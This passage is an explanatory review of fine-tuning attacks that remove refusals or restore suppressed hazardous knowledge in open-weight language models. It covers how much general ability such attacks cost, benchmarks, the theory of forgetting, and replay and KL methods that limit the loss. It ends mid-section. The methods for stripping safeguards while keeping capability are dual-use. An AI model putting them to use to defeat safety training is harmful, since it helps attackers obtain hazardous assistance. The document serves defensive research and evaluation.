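# Loss of general ability when fine-tuning attacks restore hazardous capabilities in language models

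## How safeguards are trained away and how lost ability is measured

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and some also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can undo that work by training the model further. This training may restore the model's ability to answer questions about poisons or malware but also make it worse at arithmetic, law or ordinary conversation. This damage matters to defenders because it might make the attack less worthwhile or reveal it.

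In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models with nine methods, and for each pairing of model and method they searched for the version of the attack that drew out the most harmful answers. When the search put no limit on side effects, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam on which blind guessing earns about 11%.

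Whether that attack succeeded depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants abusive text in bulk may not mind the damage, but it probably makes the model useless to someone who wants competent help with a long technical project. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if harmful answers increase while general capability, meaning ability on tasks unrelated to the hazard, largely survives. They concede that not every attacker needs general capability, but they use this rule because a model can otherwise get a high harmfulness score while being too impaired to help anyone do much.

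### Open weights and further training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is any later round of training, usually a much smaller one. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into an assistant and to teach it to refuse some requests. Each step changes the model's weights slightly to make the answers in a batch of examples more likely. This works whatever the examples contain, so fine-tuning can also train a model to comply with requests it was taught to refuse.

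Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way that is now standard. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, so that the matrix in use becomes

W = W₀ + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same dimensions as W₀, but together they contain far fewer numbers than W₀ does. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the file that stores the changes from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

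LoRA's thin matrices limit the number of independent directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they can move, so using LoRA does not guarantee that an attack will do little damage. Subtracting the correction BA restores the original model exactly, so an attacker can keep the undamaged version for every task it does not refuse.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations to weaken its safeguards, and harmful fine-tuning does this by training the model further on harmful or hazardous material. In the threat model of Hossain and colleagues, the attacker has complete access to the weights, may use any method, and may try many times and keep the best result. The developer acts once, before release. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deep Ignorance* that nobody can recall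 copies of a model after its release.

The released model's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise earlier open releases for reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts as shipped. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the models Wallace's team tested, accepts that a rigorous assessment must include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

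Companies that keep their weights private face a narrower version of the problem when they sell fine-tuning as a service. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain that the customer chooses only the training data, while the provider runs the training, can inspect or filter the data, and hosts the finished model on its own servers.

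### Removing refusals and recovering knowledge

The term "harmful fine-tuning" covers two different kinds of attack. Refusal removal makes a model answer harmful requests with knowledge it already has. Knowledge recovery restores hazardous knowledge that the developer suppressed or removed, or teaches hazardous knowledge that the model never learned.

Removing refusals is relatively easy because training only has to change the model's willingness to comply. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded the company's gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores stayed about the same on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using specialist data and assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Biology scores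 rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. A higher hazard score after an attack can therefore reflect both effects, and distinguishing them requires a separate baseline from a model that doesn't refuse.

The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover hazardous knowledge depends on how the developer tried to remove it. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 steps. That is hardly more work than removing refusals, and it suggests that much of the knowledge had stayed in the weights, even though ordinary questions no longer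 elicited it.

Data filtering removes hazardous text before pretraining, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text and then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted the attacks throughout. According to the same team's review of earlier work, safeguards that developers add after pretraining fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

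The gap matters because a model tends to forget more of its other abilities as narrow training goes on. An attacker who needs only a handful of steps is unlikely to do much of this damage, but teaching a subject from scratch takes enough training that it could do a lot. If the damage offers any protection, it is more likely to do so when the attacker must teach the model knowledge it never had.

### Putting a number on the damage

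Collateral loss is the fall in general capability that an attack causes, relative to the same model just before the attack:

collateral loss = (score before − score after) ÷ score before

If a model scores 60% on a general exam before an attack and 51% after it, its collateral loss is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. One author may describe this as a nine-point drop and another as a 15% drop, so it helps to check whether a paper reports losses in percentage points or relative to the starting score. Hossain and colleagues cap the tolerated loss at 10% of the starting score.

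By this formula, the Qwen3-8B attack reduced the model's score by 69%. This understates the loss of ability, because a model with no ability can still score points on a multiple-choice exam by guessing. The model lost about 85% of the part of its score above the guessing level. The distortion is worse on exams with four options, where guessing earns 25%. On such an exam, a model that starts at 60% and loses all ability shows a loss of only 58%.

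The "before" score in the formula should be measured after any defence is added, because many defences themselves reduce a model's general ability. That loss affects users whether or not anyone attacks the model. Suppose the invented model scored 64% until its developer added a defence that lowered its score to 60%, a relative loss of about 6%. Measuring the attack's effect from 64% would give a loss of 20%, which would wrongly include the loss caused by the defence.

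Real defences can reduce general ability by much more than 6%. One of the best known is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates attacks during safety training so that the model learns to withstand them. Hossain and colleagues tested a public TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Such a low baseline also makes later attacks look harmless to general ability, because the model has little left to lose.

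### What the benchmarks measure

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the test that most of this literature uses to measure general capability. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and mostly tests recall. Graduate students collected many of the questions from practice papers for real exams. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) observed in *MMLU-Pro* that the leading models all scored about 86–87% on MMLU, and they made a harder successor with 12,032 questions, up to ten options each, and more problems that require step-by-step reasoning. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from one point on MMLU to nine on MMLU-Pro. Because MMLU-Pro separates strong models more widely, it should also detect damage that MMLU would miss, particularly to reasoning.

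Small drops in MMLU or MMLU-Pro scores are hard to trust. Wang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt alone shifted MMLU scores by 4–5% and MMLU-Pro scores by about 2%. Using only some of the questions also adds sampling error. Hossain's team used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save compute, which gives a score near 45% a margin of error of about four points either way, though using the same questions before and after fine-tuning reduces the error in the measured change.

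Multiple-choice tests can also miss a severe loss of ability. In the tests by Che and colleagues, unlearning with TAR lowered the Llama model's MMLU score from 0.64 to 0.54, but its score on MT-Bench, which requires long written answers, fell from 0.78 to 0.12. The model still chose the right answer fairly often but struggled to write fluent text. Hossain and colleagues defend their reliance on MMLU-Pro by reporting that when tampering lowered that score by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. This is good evidence that a fall in MMLU-Pro means broad damage, but it doesn't show how often the other abilities fail while MMLU-Pro holds steady. Missing those failures is the error that would matter most to someone judging whether an attack left the model intact.

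Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released with *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 1,273 four-option questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not itself dangerous, so researchers can publish them. According to Li's team, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same warning about the chemistry questions and adds that they do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation.

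High scores on WMDP-Bio are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open models at 78–86%, with almost no refusals, so the test barely measures the effect of refusal training and is useful mainly for studying knowledge recovery. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used a subset that drops questions other models could guess from the options alone. For general capability, they report separate scores on two parts of MMLU. One excludes the four biology-related subjects and covers knowledge largely unrelated to the text they had filtered out. The other covers high-school and college biology, which is harmless knowledge that a safeguard should leave in place.

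StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, covers willingness. It puts 313 forbidden requests to a model, and a second language model grades each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal scores 0. Any other reply is rated from 0 to 1 on how specific it is and how convincing it is, and its score is the average of the two ratings. For example, a reply rated 0.5 for being specific and 0.3 for being convincing scores 0.4. Earlier graders often gave full credit to any reply that was not an explicit refusal, even gibberish.

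The formula thus includes some measure of ability, yet the damaged Qwen3-8B still scored as highly harmful, and the choice of requests probably explains much of this. Souly and colleagues picked requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the replies would endanger nobody. A model can lose most of its ability in physics and law and still manage tasks at that level. A high StrongREJECT score therefore shows that the model no longer refuses, but it is very little evidence that the model can help with anything difficult.

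### Damage as a cost and damage as a signal

Collateral loss hinders an attacker who needs a capable model, but only if it affects abilities the attacker will use. This holds on a private computer as well as on a company's server, and nobody has to notice the attack. Someone who wants laboratory advice may not care if the model gets worse at history and law, but a drop in multi-step reasoning may ruin the plan. The attacker can also run the same public tests as the defender on several versions of the model and keep the best one.

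Loss of general ability is useful as a signal of tampering only if someone other than the attacker can test the altered model. When the attacker has downloaded the weights, usually nobody else can. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can measure the loss much more easily, because it has the model from before and after the customer's training and can run the same tests on both. An outsider who finds a modified model on the internet must first identify the original model to get a baseline score.

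Even the provider can miss a rise in harmful output if it checks only whether the customer's task works. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model to classify the sentiment of short texts, mixing rising shares of harmful examples into the data. Harmful output rose steeply with the share of harmful examples, while accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed.

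## Why narrow training damages other abilities

A neural network can lose old abilities when it learns new ones because the same weights serve both. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a severe case from a 1989 study by McCloskey and Cohen. They taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 3 + 1, until it got all of them right, then trained it only on sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of training and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round, it could not answer any of them.

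Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. People in comparable experiments forget gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise from examples. Early designs that stored memories with less overlap forgot less, but some generalised less well.

Other early experiments suggest that the addition network is a poor guide to language models. McRae and Hetherington found that pretraining a network on random samples from a well-structured subject eliminated catastrophic forgetting when the network later learned more of that subject. Language models get an enormous amount of pretraining. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that had apparently lost its old material could often relearn it quickly, so a low score doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone. Later work found cases where more of the knowledge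 was lost.

### When gradients conflict

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. The gradient of the loss has one number per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

Let a be the gradient of the loss on the narrow task, b the gradient of the loss on general tasks, and η the step size. A step on the narrow task changes the weights by −ηa. Over such a short distance the general loss is close to a straight slope, so

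change in general loss ≈ −η(a · b)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, in which case the narrow step also improves general ability, and a negative value means the step harms it. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. The dot product is the same in either order, so if narrow training harms general ability, general training also harms the narrow task.

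Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the narrow loss is a = (1, 0), the gradient of the general loss is b = (−0.6, 0.8), and the learning rate is η = 0.1. A step that follows only the narrow gradient lowers the narrow loss by 0.1, because a · a = 1, and raises the general loss by 0.06, because a · b = −0.6. If each step instead follows the sum of the gradients, a + b = (0.4, 0.8), both losses fall by 0.04, because the dot product of this sum with either gradient is 0.4. The model then loses no general ability, but it learns the narrow task at 40% of the original speed.

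This example doesn't require giving b equal weight. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, check each proposed step against the gradients of the old tasks. If the step would increase the loss on an old task, they replace it with the closest step that would not. Here, the replacement step follows (0.64, 0.48), which is a + 0.6b. It leaves the general loss unchanged and lowers the narrow loss by 0.064.

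When two gradients of length one conflict, this correction keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the progress on the narrow task, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Even in a severe conflict, with c = −0.9, 19% of the progress remains. It falls to zero only when b = −a. In that case the equal-weight update a + b is also zero, and no small step can improve one task without harming the other.

The correction removes only the damage that the linear approximation captures. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) proves that the remaining damage per step shrinks with the square of the step size. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps should therefore cut the total remaining damage by about half.

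*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tests the link between gradients and forgetting in a toy system by varying how similar a second task is to the first. When the tasks were identical, their gradients pointed in the same direction and there was no forgetting. Forgetting was greatest when the second task demanded opposite outputs for the same inputs, which made the gradients point in opposite directions. For tasks between these extremes, the angle between the gradients varied a good deal, partly because a gradient can be very small near a compromise between the tasks. The angle therefore indicates conflict at one point in training but cannot by itself predict total forgetting.

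Hazardous and general tasks rarely contradict each other. A model can answer questions about toxins and still answer history questions correctly. If learning about toxins makes it worse at history questions, the likely reason is that both abilities depend on some of the same weights. A different change to the weights might avoid the conflict.

### Distance and curvature

Pretraining usually lasts long enough to bring a model near a minimum of its general loss, where b is close to zero. The formula above then implies that the first narrow step does almost no harm. To explain the damage that follows, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the next term of the approximation:

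rise in general loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Here Δ is the total change in the weights and ‖Δ‖ is its length. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface bends, and κ is the surface's curvature in the direction of Δ. Doubling the length of Δ quadruples the damage, but its direction can matter far more. If the curvature is 100 along one weight and 0.01 along another, changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the general loss by 0.5, while the same change to the second raises it by only 0.00005.

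This fits with the account of conflicting gradients. As the weights move by Δ, the gradient of the general loss grows from zero to roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. If narrow training keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, the general gradient opposes it more and more strongly. Interference can therefore be negligible at the start of an attack and serious by the end, which is one reason long attacks tend to do more damage than short ones.

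Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive a ceiling from the same formula:

forgetting ≤ ½ λₘₐₓ ‖Δ‖²

where λₘₐₓ is the curvature in the steepest direction. They tested the idea on small image-recognition tasks, using training settings that led to either flat or sharp minima. Forgetting averaged 1.6 on their scale when both tasks used the flat settings and 19.4 when both used the sharp ones. With flat settings for the first task only, it was 4.8, against 12.5 with flat settings for the second task only. The surface left by the original training thus mattered more than the way the second task was trained. A developer controls that surface before releasing a model, while the attacker controls how far the weights move afterwards.

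The real damage is usually far below this ceiling. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the steepest direction. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) similarly concludes that the flatter the old minimum, the more solutions to the new task cause little or no forgetting. A language model has billions of weights, so an attacker has many directions to choose from.

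Curvature may also differ between refusals and capabilities. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same ceiling to language models trained on safety and capability tasks in turn. Models may forget more when safety training comes before capability training than in the reverse order, and the paper's curvature measurements could explain why. If so, the difference helps an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals without losing its capabilities.

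All of this holds only near the model's original weights. Watts and colleagues warn that low curvature there does not guarantee anything about the effect of larger changes. French describes "weight cliffs", places where a tiny change in the weights destroys what a network has learned.

The training material also affects how far each step moves the weights. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that, for small steps, the forgetting from one step is at most roughly a constant times η√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the current loss on the new material. When a model predicts the material badly, the gradient can be large, and a large gradient moves the weights further. The result is only an upper limit with an unknown constant, but it suggests that teaching a model an unfamiliar subject is riskier for its other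 abilities than getting it to say what it already knows. A model trained to refuse also starts with a high loss on harmful answers, but that loss probably falls quickly because the model already has the underlying knowledge.

### Ways to preserve old abilities

Replay mixes general or earlier training data into the new training:

L = L_narrow + λ L_general

The gradient of this combined loss is a + λb, so the equal-weight step in the two-weight example is replay with λ = 1. Any λ of at least 0.6 would have prevented forgetting in that example. A larger λ protects general ability better but slows learning of the narrow task.

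The person doing the training may not have the original data, since few developers publish it. In 1995, Robins got around this by feeding random inputs to a trained network, recording its outputs, and mixing these pairs into the new training in place of the old examples. Language models make the idea more practical because they can write text that resembles their own training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses such text for replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses public web text instead.

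Replay protects only the abilities represented in the sample of earlier training data. It can also fail depending on how similar the tasks are. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) reports that, in simplified networks, replay worked for tasks that were very similar or unrelated but did not help with tasks of intermediate similarity, an effect called "catastrophic slowing".

Regularization needs no old examples during the new training if it acts directly on the weights. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*:

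L = L_narrow + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

In this formula, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old tasks.

They derive the formula by treating what the network learned from the old task as prior evidence about good values for the weights. The exact distribution is too complex to compute, so they approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, determines how narrow the curve is for each weight. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ matches the second derivative of that loss, so the penalty is essentially the curvature formula without the interactions between weights. With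 the curvatures of 100 and 0.01 used earlier, moving the first weight adds 10,000 times as much penalty as moving the second by the same amount, so training will mostly change the second.

A uniform penalty, with the same Fᵢ for every weight, protects unimportant weights as firmly as important ones. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' image tests, it reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly. They expected a selective penalty to do better because a large network can reach the same performance with many weight settings, so a good solution to the new task probably lies close to the old solution.

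A KL penalty constrains the model's outputs and lets the weights move freely as long as the outputs stay similar. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(w) log [p₀(w) / p(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next word w, where p₀(w) is the original model's probability for that word and p(w) is the current model's. Suppose the original model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.02 if fine-tuning shifts these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and about 0.51 if it shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. The training objective is the narrow loss plus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

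For a small weight change Δ, the divergence is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix. It therefore resembles the elastic weight consolidation penalty but includes interactions between weights.

The effect of a KL penalty depends on the text used to measure it. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues compare the original and fine-tuned models on the fine-tuning examples, with the distributions in the reverse order. This penalty directly opposes learning the new task, and it protects other abilities only if limiting change on those examples also limits it elsewhere. Marek and colleagues measure the divergence on general text, which leaves the model freer to change on the new task. They show that when the original model wrote that text, the KL penalty and ordinary replay have the same gradient on average. The KL gradient is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible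 next words, while replay uses only the word that appeared.

Low-rank updates, such as LoRA's correction BA, restrict the directions in which the weights can move. But as Riemer, Miehling and colleagues stress, BA can still change every entry of the full weight matrix. If the general loss rises steeply in the permitted directions, the damage can be severe.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) gives a condition under which a layer's outputs for old inputs stay exactly the same. If x is an input to the layer and ΔW is the change in its weights, the output changes by ΔW x, so ΔW x must be 0 for every old input. For LoRA, where ΔW = BA, this means BAx = 0 for all the general inputs that matter. Ordinary LoRA training doesn't enforce this condition, and Marek and colleagues found a case where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot more.

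### How much a model can hold

None of these methods can preserve everything if the model has no room left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2–4 bits of information per parameter. If its total capacity is C bits, it already stores K bits, and the new task needs B more that it can't derive from what it knows, then

information lost ≥ K + B − C

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Better optimization can't get below this limit.

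Marek and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning small models on Spanish while penalising changes to their existing abilities. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers sometimes train small commercial models on even more data, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

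Some of the fragility of heavily trained models probably comes from curvature, though. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the general loss by about 0.5 after standard pretraining, but by about 0.1 for the same progress on code when pretraining also favoured flat minima. Both models had the same size and amount of training text, so lack of capacity can't fully explain the larger increase.

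A model may have to lose very little stored information to learn a narrow hazardous subject. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits. If the new subject took 50 million bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, even a completely full model would have to lose only about 0.3% of its stored information. Removing refusals should take even less room. Real fine-tuning could destroy much more, because it doesn't overwrite the least useful information first. Even a small loss could affect an important ability.

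### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants a competent model has to solve a constrained problem:

maximize H(θ) subject to G(θ) ≥ (1 − δ) G(θ₀)

H is hazardous capability, G is general capability, θ₀ is the released weights, and δ is the largest loss of G the attacker will accept. Hossain and colleagues use this form with δ = 0.1 and a score for harmful answers in place of H. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) define the goal similarly in *A Few Steps Further* and point out that a defender can succeed by preventing the attacker from either restoring H or keeping the loss of G within δ.

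Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method solves a stricter version of the problem, in which no loss on an old task may rise at any step. An attacker can let general ability fall during training and restore it later, because only the final model has to meet the floor. Replay uses a weight instead of a floor. It trains the model to raise H + λG, where H is hazardous capability and G is general ability, so one unit of G counts as much as λ units of H. If the finished model falls below the floor, the attacker can raise λ and train again.

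The theory predicts an unavoidable loss of general ability when no weights within the attacker's reach combine the hazardous capability with the required general capability. This could happen because the model has no spare capacity, or because the two tasks demand incompatible outputs for the same inputs. Opposed gradients could also block the attacker, but only if they persist along every path the attacker could take. If the gradients are exactly opposed only at the released weights, a larger change to the weights may reach a point where they are not. Some defences try to create this opposition. Zloczower and colleagues describe one, SEAM, which trains the model so that its gradients for harmful and general tasks oppose each other.

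Ordinary models need not meet any of these conditions. Ordinary training isn't designed to make the two gradients exact opposites, and hazardous biology draws on many of the same facts as harmless biology, so learning one may even help with the other. The OpenAI team's attack on gpt-oss-120b removed refusals and left general scores about the same, which shows that weights that combine the two exist.

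Restoring hazardous knowledge without losing general ability is harder when the developer filtered that knowledge out before pretraining. A model of the same size trained on unfiltered text can hold both kinds of knowledge, so size alone doesn't prevent the filtered model from doing so. But getting there by fine-tuning may take suitable general data, smaller steps and much more computing time. An attacker without these may have to accept a weaker model, even though a better one is possible in principle.

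## Experiments on preventing forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Most measurements of forgetting in language models come from harmless fine-tuning. Researchers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing headlines, and test its other abilities before and after. A 2025 study of replay by Riemer and colleagues found some of the largest losses. They used LoRA to train four Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 examples of a single writing task, and repeated this for five tasks. The average score on six benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU and tests of coding and instruction following, fell by 15.4 points, about a quarter of the starting score. The 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score before fine-tuning.

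Other studies found much less forgetting to prevent. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7–8 billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. After the last stage, models trained without replay scored only 1.1–1.9 points lower on MMLU than models trained with the best form of replay. Lu's team replayed material from the earlier stages rather than pretraining text, so the small gap could mean either that the models forgot little or that this kind of replay does little to prevent forgetting.

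The evidence on model size is also mixed. In tests by Riemer and colleagues, larger models started with higher scores and lost a larger share of them, 19% for the smallest model and 31% for the largest. Marek and colleagues found the opposite among much smaller models that all started with the same pretraining loss. One possible reason is that Riemer's team chose its training settings on the 3-billion-parameter model and used them for every size, and those settings may have been too aggressive for the largest.

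### Replay and KL penalties

Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting the web text. A KL penalty on general text led to the least forgetting, and replay with ordinary next-word training did almost as well.

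The same team found that lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same skill, and below a certain rate there was no further benefit. With replay, the models could train quickly and still keep most of their old ability. Replay also made more difference than model size did. It failed only when a model had little spare capacity, as in the Spanish experiment on heavily trained small models.

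Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can speed up learning of a new task when data on that task are scarce, even though it spends training steps on unrelated text. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and gave them only 4 million tokens of new material. To keep the total amount of training equal, they shortened pretraining whenever they added replay. They estimated that standard fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much new material to match the result with replay for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

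The gains were larger in mid-training, where the new material arrives at the end of one continuous training run instead of in a separate stage. Replay there had the same effect as using 2.06 times as much data for instruction following, 1.85 times for mathematics and 1.53 times for code. Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the new material earlier. When three quarters of the code data had already appeared during pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

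Kotha and Liang also tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web-navigation task and by 2% on questions in Basque. These gains show that replay need not hinder learning of new tasks, but Kotha and Liang did not measure how much general ability it preserved in these tests.

Riemer and colleagues measured both the gain from fine-tuning and the forgetting, and the table gives their averages over the four models. The gain is in points on a 100-point scale of similarity to reference answers, on which the models started at about 81.

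| Method | Loss of general ability (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay of open web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak KL penalty | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Medium KL penalty | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Strong KL penalty | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and weak KL penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| The same with more web text | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The KL penalty alone could prevent nearly all the forgetting, but only by reducing the gain by more than a quarter. Combining a weak penalty with replay reduced forgetting by about 87% without reducing the gain. The extra computing was modest for such a small training set. The penalty added little to it because LoRA leaves the original model intact for comparison.

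These models could already do the writing tasks fairly well and had little to learn. A penalty that keeps a model close to its old answers might interfere more with learning a new task when that task requires facts the model has never seen.

### Replay without the original data

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model need a substitute for its unpublished pretraining data. Riemer's team used web text in place of the Qwen models' own pretraining data, and it still prevented about two thirds of the forgetting.

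Substitute text doesn't always work this well. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's training data is unpublished, so they substituted the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-word training on this text made the model forget more than fine-tuning with no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn yet another unfamiliar body of text. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting, because it only trains the model to keep its existing predictions.

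The language of the replayed text may also matter. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on Brazilian clinical guidelines and replayed web text that was mostly in English, but most of the tests of retained ability were in Portuguese. Replay helped slightly with the smaller training set and less with the larger one, and it lowered performance on the guidelines with both.

A weight penalty needs data to estimate which weights matter, and substitute data can also be used for this. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty preserved about 4 percentage points more of the model's earlier ability than plain LoRA did. It preserved more when the substitute data covered a wider range of subjects.

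The other option is to have the model generate its own replay text. In the Verilog experiment, a KL penalty on text generated by the Llama model worked as well as one on the OLMo data. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay, but their models' text was too repetitive to help much. Differences in how the text was sampled probably explain part of this disagreement. Neither team tested self-generated replay on a wide range of large models.

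Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions and compared mixing in public instruction data with mixing in data the model wrote itself. The model averaged 39.0 on four difficult benchmarks before the medical training. With one of eight public datasets mixed in, it averaged between 35.9 and 38.8 afterward, and mathematics scores fell the most, from 23.3 to as low as 15.4. With instructions and answers the model wrote itself, it averaged 38.8, matching the best public dataset. Letting the model select its best answers raised the average to 39.1, and adding answers from two other models raised it to 39.2.

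The last few tenths of a point are too small to mean much. Ding and Wang also do not report a run without replay, so their results show that the choice of general data matters, but not how much ability replay preserved.

In the largest example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes training NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super in Welsh and in operating a computer terminal. NVIDIA publishes the model's training data, so Drayson could replay some of it along with text the model had generated. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on a Welsh version of a science test and from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks. School mathematics stayed at about 94% and instruction following at 90.2%. The project was not a controlled comparison, and the training also used LoRA and small steps, so replay may be only part of the reason the model kept these abilities.

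### Controlling the learning rate

FINCH, a method from Prashant and colleagues, uses no old data. It builds on the limit they proved for how much a model can forget in one training step. The method takes small steps while the model predicts the new material badly and larger ones as its predictions improve.

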